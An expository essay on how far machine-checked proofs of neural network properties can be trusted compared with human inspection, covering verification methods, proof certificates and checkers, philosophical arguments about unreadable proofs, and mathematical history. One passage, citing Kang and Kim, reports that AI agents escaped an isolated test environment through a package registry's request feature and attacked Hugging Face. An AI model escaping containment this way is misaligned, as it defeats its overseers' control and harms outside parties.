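# Trust in machine-checked proofs of neural network properties compared with human inspection

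## What a proof about a neural network states and what has to be trusted

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network never misbehaves on a stated set of inputs. Engineers want such proofs because a network learns its behaviour from examples, and good results on those examples don't show what it does on all other inputs. Research on the problem dates back to the early 2000s and at first mostly concerned avionics, according to *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018). Interest revived in the mid-2010s, after researchers found that a tiny change to a correctly classified input can make a network misclassify it. The proofs are often far too long to read, many verifiers report only their conclusion, and verifiers are complicated programs with bugs. Anyone who relies on a verifier has to decide how much to trust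 it, and whether human inspection would give better grounds for trust.

### A small network and a property

A feed-forward network computes in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and passes the result z through an activation function. One of the most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU neuron is called active in the first case and inactive in the second. Apart from this case distinction at each neuron, a ReLU network uses only linear arithmetic.

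A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is enough to show how verification works. Let x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and let

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

For the inputs 0.9 and 0.1, h1 is 0.8, h2 is 0, and the output y is 0.8.

A property is a precise statement about a network, usually that every input in a given set produces an output in a given set. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write it as "for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))", where f is the network, P picks out the inputs and Q the acceptable outputs. In the small network, P is the condition that x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and Q will be y ≤ 1.5. A requirement for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu has the same form. Its networks turn five measurements of a nearby aircraft into one of five advisories, and its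 designers required that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

Most image classifiers have no such list of requirements, because nobody can define in advance which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. The usual substitute is local robustness, which means that the classifier's answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of one given input. Cordeiro and colleagues give a numerical variant, in which the output may move by at most a small amount δ. Suppose that the small network classifies a pair of inputs as "far apart" when y exceeds 0.5 and as "close" otherwise. It classifies (0.9, 0.1) as "far apart". If each input may move by up to 0.1, y stays at 0.6 or above, so the network is robust there at distance 0.1. It is not robust at distance 0.2, because (0.7, 0.3) gives y = 0.4 and the answer changes to "close". Local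 robustness is a modest property, because it does not show that the answer at the given input is right and it covers no input outside the stated distance.

### Proof by bounding and splitting

A verifier can first try to prove y ≤ 1.5 by bounding each neuron separately. Since both inputs lie between 0 and 1, x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for h2. Adding the two bounds gives y ≤ 2, which is too weak to prove the property.

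The bound of 2 is loose because it doesn't account for the link between the two neurons. An output of y = 2 would require both x1 − x2 = 1 and x2 − x1 = 1, which is impossible. The bound is still correct, because the interval from 0 to 2 contains every output the network can produce, along with many it can't. If such an over-approximation lies wholly within the acceptable outputs, so do the real outputs, and the property holds. This bound would have been enough to prove y ≤ 2.5, for example. If the over-approximation includes unacceptable outputs, the property may or may not hold, and a verifier that stopped here would have to return "unknown".

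Splitting closes the gap. Either x1 ≥ x2 or x1 ≤ x2.

- If x1 ≥ x2, then h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = 0, so y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1.
- If x1 ≤ x2, then h1 = 0 and h2 = x2 − x1, so y = x2 − x1, which is again at most 1.

The two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1 throughout and the property y ≤ 1.5 holds.

This method is called branch and bound. The verifier bounds the output, and where the bound is too loose, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each of them, splitting again if necessary. The cases form a tree, with the original problem at the root and a finished case at each leaf. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) recast the leading earlier methods as special cases of branch and bound, and according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), most modern verifiers use it.

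Practical verifiers rarely use only separate intervals. Many use linear relaxation, which replaces each undecided ReLU with straight lines above and below it. In the small network, the upper lines are h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. Adding them gives h1 + h2 ≤ 1, which proves the property without a split. The relaxation is still inexact. Where x1 = x2, it allows h1 to be as large as 0.5, while the true value is 0. In a deep network, such errors carry over from layer to layer, and the verifier still has to split.

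A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time. Bounding on its own is sound but incomplete, as the failure at y ≤ 2 shows. Splitting restores completeness because, as *Beta-CROWN* (2021) notes of its own method, nothing non-linear remains once every undecided ReLU has a fixed phase, and linear arithmetic can then settle each case exactly. But splitting N neurons can produce up to 2^N cases, one for each combination of active and inactive. That is 4 cases for the small network and more than 10^30 for a network with 100 ReLUs. Good verifiers avoid checking most of these cases, much as one split settled both neurons above, but no known method does so reliably.

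Soundness in this sense is primarily a property of an algorithm, and it is often easy to prove on paper. That proof does not guarantee that the compiled program is sound. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), even complete verifiers are prone to implementation bugs and numerical imprecision, either of which can make a verifier report a false property as proved.

### Why SAT is easier to test than UNSAT

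Verifiers usually work on the negation of the property. For the small network, the verifier checks whether any input with x1 and x2 between 0 and 1 gives y greater than 1.5. The answer SAT (satisfiable) means that such an input exists and is a counterexample to the property. The answer UNSAT means that none exists, so the property holds.

The stricter property y ≤ 0.9 is false, and a verifier could show this by returning the input (1, 0). Anyone can check the result by running the network once on that input, which gives y = 1. They don't need to trust the verifier or know how it found the input. If a faulty verifier returned (0.5, 0) instead, the run would expose the mistake by giving y = 0.5, which satisfies the property.

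No single run can confirm an UNSAT answer. Running the network on a grid of 101 by 101 points might turn up no value of y above 1, but those 10,201 runs would leave the points in between untested, and covering them requires a proof about how fast y can change. Grids also become impractical as the number of inputs grows. For a small image of 28 by 28 pixels, allowing just two values per pixel already gives 2^784 possible images, a number with 237 digits. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that a reported error is easy to confirm, while a report that no error exists usually comes with nothing to examine.

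The asymmetry probably has a deeper cause than the habits of tool builders. Deciding such queries for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every SAT answer has a short witness (the counterexample), but nobody knows a method that always finds the answer quickly. Isac and colleagues point out that guaranteed short proofs for every UNSAT answer would establish NP = coNP. Whether that equality holds is a major open question, and most specialists expect the answer to be no. Some UNSAT results may therefore have no short proof for a person to read. This limit applies to the worst case, and particular proofs can still be short, as with the two-line UNSAT proof for the small network.

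A wrong SAT result wastes a few hours, but a wrong UNSAT result can lead someone to deploy an unsafe network, with no routine way to notice the error. Trust is therefore a problem almost entirely for UNSAT results.

### Levels of result and the trusted base

The trusted base of a result is everything that must work correctly for the result to be true. Its size depends on what the verifier outputs.

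| Result | What the user receives | What the user must trust, besides specification, compiler and hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | The word UNSAT | The whole verifier: input reading, simplification, bounding, splitting, arithmetic and any outside solver that it calls |
| Verdict with a certificate | UNSAT and a record from which another program can confirm it | The checker that reads the record, including its arithmetic |
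| Certificate with a proved checker | The same record, and a formal proof that the checker accepts only correct records | The proof assistant's kernel, the formal statement of what "correct" means, and any unproved code that reads the files or prints the answer |

If the verifier returns only a verdict, the user of the small network sees just the claim that y never exceeds 1.5. A bug anywhere in the verifier could have produced the same verdict.

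A certificate for the small network would record the split on the sign of x1 − x2 and, for each case, a short piece of linear arithmetic showing that y > 1.5 is impossible. The checker confirms that the cases cover everything and redoes the arithmetic. It does not repeat the search that led to the split, so it can be a much simpler program than the verifier. The verifier then no longer has to be trusted, because if it goes wrong and writes a bad certificate, the checker rejects it. In practice, part of the verifier may still have to be trusted. Isac and colleagues added certificates to the verifier Marabou, but the certificates did not cover a first step in which Marabou simplified each query.

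The checker still has to be trusted, and even a small program can be wrong. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers, all of them tools for general logical problems rather than neural networks. Such defects are a reason to want a checker that has itself been proved correct. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents one for Marabou's certificates. It is written in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant (a program for writing proofs and checking them step by step).

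The theorem for one of Philipp's checkers is that if the checker accepts, the bytes of the input file describe an unsatisfiable formula. The mention of bytes matters because a checker that misread the file could give a valid proof about the wrong formula. In one of Philipp's tests, a deliberately damaged checker still passed formal verification although it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected, because the proof covered the checker's reasoning but not the lines that choose which answer to print. Philipp extended the proof to cover that choice, but the code that physically writes the answer still has to be trusted.

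Even with a proved checker, people still have to trust the specification, the formal text that states the property. Suppose someone swaps two numbers and requires x1 to be at least 1 and at most 0. No input meets that condition, so the query is UNSAT for every network, and a proved checker will rightly accept the certificate. In Philipp's judgement, specifications are the most important part of the trusted base, and no tool can check that they express what their author meant.

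Specifications for neural networks are also hard to read. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the standard query language, VNN-LIB, has no formal semantics, and that a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB. The person writing the specification must also negate the property by hand. The network is stored in a separate file format, ONNX, which has no formal semantics either. A proof about the ONNX file applies to the deployed network only if the conversion was faithful and differences such as rounding don't invalidate the property.

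### What a person can inspect

Human inspection can mean reading the proof, the verifier's code or the network, and each of these supports a different conclusion.

The case split above is surveyable, meaning that a competent person can read it through and follow it. Anyone who does so can check that one result without a verifier. Larger proofs are hard to check this way. In experiments on ACAS Xu, Isac and colleagues obtained 113 UNSAT results whose proof trees had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, an average of roughly 13,000 cases per result. Checking a sample of these cases can raise confidence but doesn't complete the proof, because a proof by cases fails if any case fails.

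Reading the verifier's code tests a more general claim, that the program is sound on every query. If a reader could establish this, the verifier's verdicts would be enough without accompanying proofs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes a mature verifier as a complex library spanning several platforms and calls direct formal verification of one close to infeasible. An informal reading takes less work but also proves less. A checker is more promising to read. When it has no correctness proof, trust in its answers rests partly on the people who wrote and reviewed it, so machine and human evidence are not neatly separate.

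Reading the network means looking at its weights and structure to work out what it computes. In the small example here, anyone who notices that y is the distance between x1 and x2 has proved the property in one line and also knows why it holds, which the case split shows less directly. Such a reader may also notice problems that the specification doesn't cover. People can seldom recognize what a trained network computes in this way, and Leofante and colleagues thought it unlikely that people could check and correct trained networks by hand.

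So a comparison of machine-checked proof with human inspection has to specify which result and which inspection it is comparing. A bare UNSAT from a verifier with a history of bugs might deserve less trust than a careful reading of a ten-neuron network, while a certificate accepted by a proved checker might deserve more than any reading of a million-neuron network, provided that the specification is right. Engineers actually face cases between these two, such as a certificate with 13,000 leaves and a checker that a few people have read. In Philipp's project, AI agents wrote all the code and proofs and no person reviewed either, but a person still reviewed the specifications. The comparison therefore has to establish when a result at each level deserves more trust than a person's inspection of the proof, the code or the network, and which parts of the trusted base still depend on somebody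 reading carefully.

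## Philosophical arguments about proofs that no person can read

A certificate with 13,000 cases is too long for anyone to read through, so people who rely on it believe a theorem without having followed its proof. Philosophers have argued about such beliefs since the late 1970s, after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem by using a computer to check far more cases than a person could. The debate had little practical importance in pure mathematics, but it matters more for neural networks, because someone may deploy a network in reliance on a proof that nobody has read.

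### Surveyability and the charge of empiricism

Ludwig Wittgenstein, who died long before the four-colour proof, held that a mathematical proof must be surveyable. This doesn't mean short or easy, as Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, explains. People must be able to reproduce the proof and to recognize whether they have reproduced the same one. Applied to computer proofs, the condition gives a simple argument:

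1. A proof is something that people can reproduce and recognize as the same proof.
2. People can't do this with a calculation of many thousands of cases.
3. So such a calculation is not a proof.

The case split for the small network passes easily because one reader can write it out from memory and another can confirm that the two versions match. Nobody could do that with 13,000 cases, but a computer can copy a certificate exactly and compare the copy with the original. The argument depends on whether people have to recognize the match themselves. If a machine comparison counts, certificates pass and only a bare verdict fails, because the only way to reproduce it is to run the same program again. Another possible reply is that the first premise describes how mathematicians have used proofs so far and gives no reason to think a longer derivation fails to establish its conclusion.

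Wittgenstein also distinguished proofs from experiments, and Secco and Pereira (2017) trace how that distinction entered the four-colour dispute. Thomas Tymoczko put computer proofs on the side of experiments in 1979. He accepted that people know the four-colour theorem to be true, but he held that they know it empirically. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, reconstruct his argument roughly as follows:

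1. Nobody can check the computer's part of the proof step by step.
2. Anyone who believes the theorem therefore relies on the premise that carefully written programs reliably output true claims.
3. That premise is about a piece of equipment, and only experience can support it.
4. Knowledge that depends on such a premise is empirical.
5. So our knowledge of the four-colour theorem is empirical.

This conclusion is mild, since engineers also trust brakes and bridges on empirical grounds, and often they are right to. The second premise is useful for network verification because it identifies which claim needs evidence. Trusting a bare UNSAT result requires evidence that the whole verifier is reliable, while trusting a certificate requires evidence only that the checker is.

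### Teller, Swart and Burge

Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that surveyability concerns how people check proofs, not what makes something a proof. On this view, Appel and Haken found a new way to check proofs without changing the concept of proof. That seems right, and a file of 13,000 cases may be a valid proof whether or not anyone reads it, but the person who uses it still needs a reason to think it is valid.

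Swart (1980) argued that it is reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori (knowable by reasoning alone), however people arrive at them. On this view, whether a truth is a priori does not depend on the quality of anyone's evidence for it. In the small network, y ≤ 1.5 follows from the weights by arithmetic, so no observation could overturn it, but an engineer who has only a verifier's answer can still be wrong about whether the bound follows. Swart also introduced a category between conjecture and theorem, and a bare UNSAT verdict would seem to fit there.

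Tyler Burge gave a more ambitious reply in 1998. He started from memory, in Duede and Davey's account. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof remembers having proved a lemma and carries on. She doesn't test her memory first, and her paper doesn't list the reliability of her memory among its premises. Burge extended this to computers:

1. People may believe what a resource for reasoning presents as true, unless they have a reason for doubt. Memory is such a resource.
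2. A program that carries out reasoning its users understand is another.
3. Appel and Haken's program was of this kind, since they knew exactly what it did at each point.
4. So they were entitled to believe its output without first collecting evidence that computers are reliable.

Burge treats a printout much as he treats another person's word. Both present something as true, and people may accept it unless they have reason to doubt it. He does not extend this entitlement to the claims of a genius whose explanations nobody can follow. A good track record would give people inductive grounds for believing the genius, but they would not share in the reasoning.

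The argument gives little reason to trust a bare UNSAT verdict. The entitlement lapses when there is reason for doubt, and a history of wrong results is a good reason. The program must also be transparent to its users, which Duede and Davey take to require that people know the procedure and can see how the code carries it out. People know branch and bound, but they arguably can't see how a complex verifier spread over several platforms carries it out. The opacity of the network itself is not an obstacle, because a verifier only does arithmetic on the weights. These are open to inspection in what Duede and Davey call a "numerically trivial" sense, even if nobody can say what rule the trained network follows.

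Burge and Tymoczko probably differ less in practice than in theory. Duede and Davey defend Burge but accept that people need tests to establish that a computer carries out the intended reasoning. Burge and Tymoczko still disagree about the burden of proof. Burge would let people trust a transparent program until a doubt arises, while Tymoczko's argument implies that evidence of reliability should come first. Tymoczko's order seems better for safety work, because a wrong UNSAT result can do harm before anyone has reason to doubt it.

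### Whether a proof needs readers

The most hostile argument concerned programs. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that formal verification was bound to fail:

1. A proof raises confidence in a theorem only after a community has read it, restated it, generalized it and used it.
2. A formal verification of a program is long, shallow and tedious, so nobody reads it.
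3. It has no necessary connection with the verification of any other program, so no community will form around it.
4. So verifications can't raise anyone's confidence in programs.

They support the first premise with a story about two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same mathematical object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find an error in the other's. A third group then produced a proof that agreed with the American result, and the Japanese group withdrew to reconsider. The story is also evidence against the premise. Motivated experts read two long calculations, at least one of which was wrong, and couldn't tell which. The third group's independent calculation gave them more reason to doubt the Japanese result than reading the proofs had.

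Some of their predictions have also failed. They thought fully automatic verifiers were out of the question and that the message for a real program would never read "VERIFIED". Automatic verifiers now routinely return UNSAT for network properties, partly because these properties are much narrower than a full specification of a billing system or a compiler.

The best reply to the argument is that a community can form around the checker. De Millo and colleagues recommended building general structures, so that making the structure more reliable also makes its particular instances more reliable. A checker is such a structure. Every certificate in a given format passes through it, so people have a continuing reason to read, attack and repair it. The third premise remains true of the individual proofs. If engineers retrain a network, the old certificate no longer applies because the weights have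 changed, but they can run the verifier again, and nobody has to read the new certificate either.

According to an editorial comment on a reprint of De Millo and colleagues' paper, a slight error in a formal system can invalidate every proof in it, while good informal proofs tend to survive errors. This is only partly true of network proofs. If a certificate leaves out a region of inputs, it proves nothing about that region. But a numerical error does no harm if it is smaller than the margin between the bound and the limit. The small network's output never exceeds 1 and the property allows 1.5, so the property would still hold if the bound were off by 0.1.

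Two of their other objections hold up better. One is that requirements start out informal and specifications are formal, so the step between them must be informal. The other is that a proof has value only if people wrote the specification and the program independently. This rule is easy to break when verifying networks. The small network was robust around (0.9, 0.1) at distance 0.1 but not at 0.2. An engineer could try 0.2, get a counterexample, and then report robustness at 0.1. The reported theorem would be true, but it would be poor evidence that the network is robust enough for its purpose, because the engineer chose the distance to fit the network.

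They also warned that designers who believe a proof are tempted to remove safeguards. For example, a team might remove a network's runtime monitor because a verifier returned UNSAT, even though the proof covers only the inputs in the specification.

### The model and the machine

James Fetzer's *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) raised a difficulty that no amount of reading would remove. In the summary by Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, the argument is short:

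1. A formal derivation establishes relations among formal objects.
2. The match between a formal object and a physical machine is not a relation among formal objects.
3. So no derivation can establish that a physical machine behaves as its formal model does.

Suppose the small network receives its inputs from two sensors, and a miscalibrated one reports x1 = 1.6 where the specification allows at most 1. With x2 = 0, the output is 1.6, above the limit of 1.5. The proof is still valid because it covers only inputs between 0 and 1.

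Fetzer's argument is hard to fault, but its conclusion is limited. A proof about a model still shows that a failure must come from a mismatch between the model and the machine, which tells engineers where to look. They can reduce the mismatch by modeling more of the machine, such as the rounding in its arithmetic. The argument doesn't favor human inspection of the proof, the code or the weights either. Someone who recognizes a distance function in the small network's weights has also learned something about a formal object, and would be just as surprised by the faulty sensor. Only tests on the physical system can show how the machine itself behaves, and they cover only the inputs that somebody tries.

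*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes in more detail what remains uncertain after a successful proof. The terms in the title come from logic. A Σ1 statement claims that something exists which a finite check can confirm, for example a proof of a given theorem. A Π1 statement claims that every candidate passes such a check, for example that no input ever makes a program misbehave. One instance is enough to establish a true Σ1 statement, but a true Π1 statement needs a proof when there are too many candidates to check. SAT and UNSAT answers differ in the same way.

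A proof of safety, they argue, moves the remaining risk to four places:

- the verifier, which may accept something that isn't a proof
- the theory in which the proof is written, which may be inconsistent
- the mathematical definitions, which may not express what people mean by "safe"
- the schema, their term for the link between the symbols of the model and the deployed system

Here "verifier" means the program that accepts the proof, which for a network certificate is the checker. Kang and Kim's example of a faulty schema comes from July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents escaped through a package registry, a service for fetching software. The registry could also be made to send requests from the server, but the tests had treated it only as a way to fetch packages. Kang and Kim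 point out that a proof about that model of the registry would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

For a network, the checker, the specification and the schema are the serious risks, and the theory is probably the smallest of the four, because certificates for ReLU networks use little more than linear arithmetic. Kang and Kim also show that the theory could prove a false safety theorem only if it were inconsistent. If the theorem were false, some run would violate it, and the theory could prove this by following the computation, so it would prove both the theorem and its negation. Undecidability, which occupies much of their paper, doesn't arise for a single query about a ReLU network in exact arithmetic, since a complete verifier can settle each one. It can arise when a network controls a system that runs indefinitely.

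Kang and Kim treat assurance as all or nothing, depending on whether a proof is available, and they call a system with a perfect test record but no proof a "lucky guesser". That seems too strict for practical decisions. Tests with no failures are evidence about how often a network fails on inputs like those tested, though they can't show that it never fails. And on Kang and Kim's own account, a person with a proof still has to judge how likely each of the four places is to contain an error, which is a matter of degree.

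### Proofs written by AI systems

AI systems can now write proofs faster than people can read them, and this has revived the older arguments. The change affects neural network verification less directly, because verifiers were already producing proofs that no person could read. But the recent essays provide evidence about what happens when only a machine has checked a result.

Kallel and El Louadi divide the question of whether a proof has been checked into three: whether each step follows, whether the formal statement means what people intended, and whether the result matters. They argue that a machine can answer only the first, and support this with ten mathematical results that OpenAI published in August 2026 with proofs in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. But the statements used 218 new definitions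 instead of the standard library's, and an expert would have to compare each with its usual meaning. One result, a claimed counterexample to a conjecture about certain infinite groups, was still in dispute four weeks later. The release's records listed its review status as "agent-reviewed". An earlier OpenAI result, from May, had reached the literature quickly after five mathematicians worked through the argument and published a version for human readers.

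The comparison involves two results from one company, so it can't show that human digestion made the difference, but Kallel and El Louadi's explanation is persuasive on its own. A person who checks a proof line by line has to understand the objects in it, and so also checks the statement. Machine checking removes this incidental check. This can happen with a neural network too. For the earlier specification with two swapped numbers, a checker accepts the certificate, although anyone working through the proof by hand would soon have wondered which value of x1 to use.

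Kallel and El Louadi also argue, following Fetzer, that no tool can take over the comparison between statement and intention. To compare the two mechanically, someone would have to write the intention down formally and then compare that text with the intention. The regress stops only when a person judges that a formal text means what it should, but tools can still help before that point. A program can look for an input that satisfies the specification, which would have exposed the swapped numbers. It can also run the specification on examples that people have already classified as acceptable or unacceptable.

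The full statement of a neural network property refers to the network itself, so it may contain a million weights. A person can read the conditions on inputs and outputs and confirm that the network file is the right one, but nobody can read the whole statement the way a mathematician reads a conjecture. Statements in most of mathematics are easier to inspect. According to *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), a person who verifies a formal proof needs to inspect only the definitions, the axioms and the problem statement. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) adds that the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof.

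*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), by two of the 1979 paper's three authors, responds to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. DeMillo and Lipton report that 162 of the manuscripts had proofs checked in Lean. They object that a flawless proof of a wrong specification is worthless, that the checker is itself software that people must trust, and that an unreadable proof is useless even if it is correct, because it conveys a single bit of information and no ideas.

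The first objection applies unchanged to networks. The second is partly overstated, because DeMillo and Lipton include the language model that wrote the proof among the things a reader has to trust. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out that a checker exists so that nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. DeMillo and Lipton have a stronger case about the checker, in which people found soundness bugs during 2026. They fear that one false result in a shared library could spread to everything built on it. Network certificates are less exposed to this because they usually don't depend on one another, but a fault in a shared checker could affect all of them.

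The third objection mostly does not apply to proofs about networks. An engineer who asks whether y can exceed 1.5 wants only a yes or no answer. DeMillo and Lipton concede as much when they write that they no more wish to outlaw machine-checked proofs than long, boring calculations, and a proof about a network is usually such a calculation.

In *Truth Without Comprehension*, Yu and Jia (2025) propose a different rule, under which every proof must have, for each person or program that checks it, a shortened version that the checker has the resources to check. This version may differ from the original only by an amount the checker has agreed to tolerate. One way to shorten a proof is to replace deep parts of it with cryptographic hashes (short digital fingerprints). A hash can show that nobody has altered the missing part, but not that the part is correct. For a proof with 13,000 cases, a person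 might read the first few splits and ten of the cases, but would still depend on a program for the rest. Yu and Jia acknowledge that there is no standard measure of how much meaning a summary loses, and that some proofs may have no faithful summary short enough for a person to read.

### Reading the checker instead of the proof

If nobody can read the proof, people might read the program that checks it. Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord argued for this in *Computers, Justification, and Mathematical Knowledge* (2007). They distinguished searching for a proof from checking it, and argued that only the checking has to justify belief. They concluded, against Tymoczko, that machine-checked proofs justify belief in much the same way as proofs that people can survey.

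Duede and Davey extend the point to proofs from AI systems that nobody understands. Their checker works through a proof as a person would, so that someone could say at any moment which inference it is checking and by which rule. When it reports no errors, its users learn that a correct proof exists, and hence that the theorem is true, without having to understand the system that found the proof. In the small network, the checker might take x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ 0, derive x1 − x2 ≤ 1, and detect a contradiction with y > 1.5 in the case where y = x1 − x2. For a larger proof, it would carry out 13,000 steps of this kind.

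A user who relies on a checker needs to believe that it accepts only valid certificates and that it accepted this one. People can support the first belief, which is a general claim, by reading the checker's code or proving it correct. The second rests on observing a particular run, which depends on the compiler and the hardware, so Tymoczko was right that something empirical remains. But a person who reads the proof directly also depends on observation, since they have to see each line correctly and remember what came before.

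For long proofs, reading the checker is a better use of a person's time than reading the proof. A reader who judges each of 13,000 cases correctly 99.99% of the time, with independent mistakes, still has about a 73% chance of making at least one mistake. Most people would be less accurate, and they would have to start again with the next certificate, whereas one careful reading of a checker is enough for every certificate it processes.

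The drawback is that errors in a checker are systematic. A tired reader occasionally misses an invalid step, while a faulty checker accepts every certificate that exploits its fault. DeMillo and Lipton extend the regress with Ken Thompson's 1984 observation that a corrupted compiler can sabotage a program whose source code is correct, so reading the checker's code would not reveal the problem. Kang and Kim list three responses: run a second, independent checker, prove the checker correct in another theory, or keep the checker small enough for people to check. None of these removes the need for trust. They work best in combination, because a mistake would have to get past more than one of them, and two checkers with the same fault would agree on the same wrong answer.

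If a proof checker is small enough for a person to survey, surveying it can replace surveying the proof as a way to establish that the proof's steps are valid. People still need to read the specification and test the deployed system.

### Belief without understanding

Some writers would still object that a person who has only checked the checker doesn't understand why the property holds. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) follows the mathematician William Thurston in holding that mathematics ultimately depends on creating and communicating understanding. Enayat makes a similar point with a thought experiment by Yehuda Rav, who imagined a machine that answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical question. The machine would make proofs redundant if their only purpose were to establish truth, but mathematicians would still want them because they contain methods and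 connections that a verdict leaves out.

This explains well why mathematicians value proofs, but it doesn't show that belief without understanding is unjustified. In Rav's story, people learn from the machine what is true without understanding why. De Millo and colleagues give a real example, though for another purpose. Programmers knew for years, from tests and everyday use, that one numerical algorithm was far better than its predecessor, and they used it long before anyone could prove why. De Millo and colleagues thought the programmers were right. If a good test record can justify belief without understanding, an accepted certificate from a well-examined checker presumably can too.

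Understanding is therefore a separate good, and it has practical value for anyone who depends on a network. An engineer who knows that the small network computes the distance between its inputs can see that a sensor reading of 1.6 might raise the output to 1.6. The certificate doesn't show this because it covers only inputs between 0 and 1. It also gives little help in deciding how to change the network when the requirement changes. The engineer can believe the property as stated without understanding the network, but would need either that understanding or another proof to believe anything about inputs just outside the range.

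## The record of machine-checked proofs in mathematics

Mathematics has about fifty years of evidence on two questions that the philosophical arguments leave open: how often machine-checked proofs turn out to be wrong, and how often human inspection misses an error. Mathematicians have announced several theorems whose proofs nobody could read in full, and later work has settled whether some of those proofs were correct.

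### Two proofs that referees could not finish checking

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken's 1976 proof has two parts. The first shows that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. The second shows that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest counterexample, so there is no counterexample. A computer did the second part, while people did most of the first in hundreds of pages of text and diagrams.

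Other mathematicians could repeat the computer's part with their own programs, but they had to read the rest. By 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, had worked through about 40% of the first part and found a significant error, which Appel and Haken repaired. The error was in the part written for human readers, although philosophers had worried mostly about the computer's part. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas set out to check the whole proof but gave up. They found it easier to devise a new one, with 633 arrangements, and wrote that as far as they knew nobody had verified even the hand-checkable part in full.

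In 2005, Georges Gonthier, working partly with Benjamin Werner, finished formalizing the four color theorem in the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq), confirming that the theorem is correct. Formalizing a proof means writing it so that the proof assistant's kernel can check every step. Gonthier based his version on the 1997 proof by Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas. He included the program that examines the arrangements of regions, so readers no longer have to trust it separately. He also had to fill in steps that written proofs usually omit, such as getting from a map drawn in the plane to a finite object that a computer can handle.

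The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with Samuel Ferguson, that consisted of about 300 pages and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent several years reviewing it. They reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify the computer calculations, and the editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal still published the proof in 2005.

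Hales had already started a project called Flyspeck to formalize his proof of the Kepler conjecture. In a review of a book about proof assistants, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) says he wanted to convince the world that the proof was correct. Peter Scholze, who later proposed formalizing one of his own theorems, wanted to convince himself. Flyspeck finished in 2014 and confirmed the conjecture. Its members found errors in the original text and one real gap, which they repaired. They also confirmed that Hales had missed no case in a central list of 5,128 graphs, and showed that 2,771 would have been enough.

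In both cases, the referees were right to think well of the theorem, and formalization mostly corrected the proof. Two cases are weak evidence of how often refereed proofs fail, especially since people seldom spend ten years formalizing a result they expect to be false. The referees' 99% confidence is also less reassuring for engineers than for a journal. With 99% confidence in each of the 113 UNSAT results for ACAS Xu, and assuming independent errors, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 68%.

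### Logs that would take 190,000 years to read

Proofs by SAT solvers are much longer. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one on the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. The numbers 3, 4 and 5 form a Pythagorean triple because 3² + 4² = 5².

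Heule and his colleagues gave each number a variable that is true if the number is red. The triple 3, 4, 5 then produces two clauses (lists of alternatives, at least one of which must hold). One requires at least one of the three numbers to be red, and the other requires at least one to be blue. For the numbers up to 7,824 the formula is satisfiable, and anyone can confirm this by checking the colouring the solver found. For the numbers up to 7,825 it is unsatisfiable (UNSAT). They split that problem into about a million cases, and the solver's log of its reasoning came to about 200 terabytes. At 2,000 bytes a page, that is 100 billion pages, which would take a person reading a page a minute without sleeping about 190,000 years.

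A checker can confirm such a log without knowing why the solver chose any step. Take four clauses about two statements, a and b:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

A log proving that these clauses can't all hold needs only two lines. The first line is "a". To test it, the checker sets a to false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true and clause 2 forces it to be false, so a must be true, and the checker adds this to its list. The second line is "contradiction". Since a is true, clause 3 forces b to be true and clause 4 forces it to be false. This conflict doesn't depend on any assumption, so the clauses are unsatisfiable.

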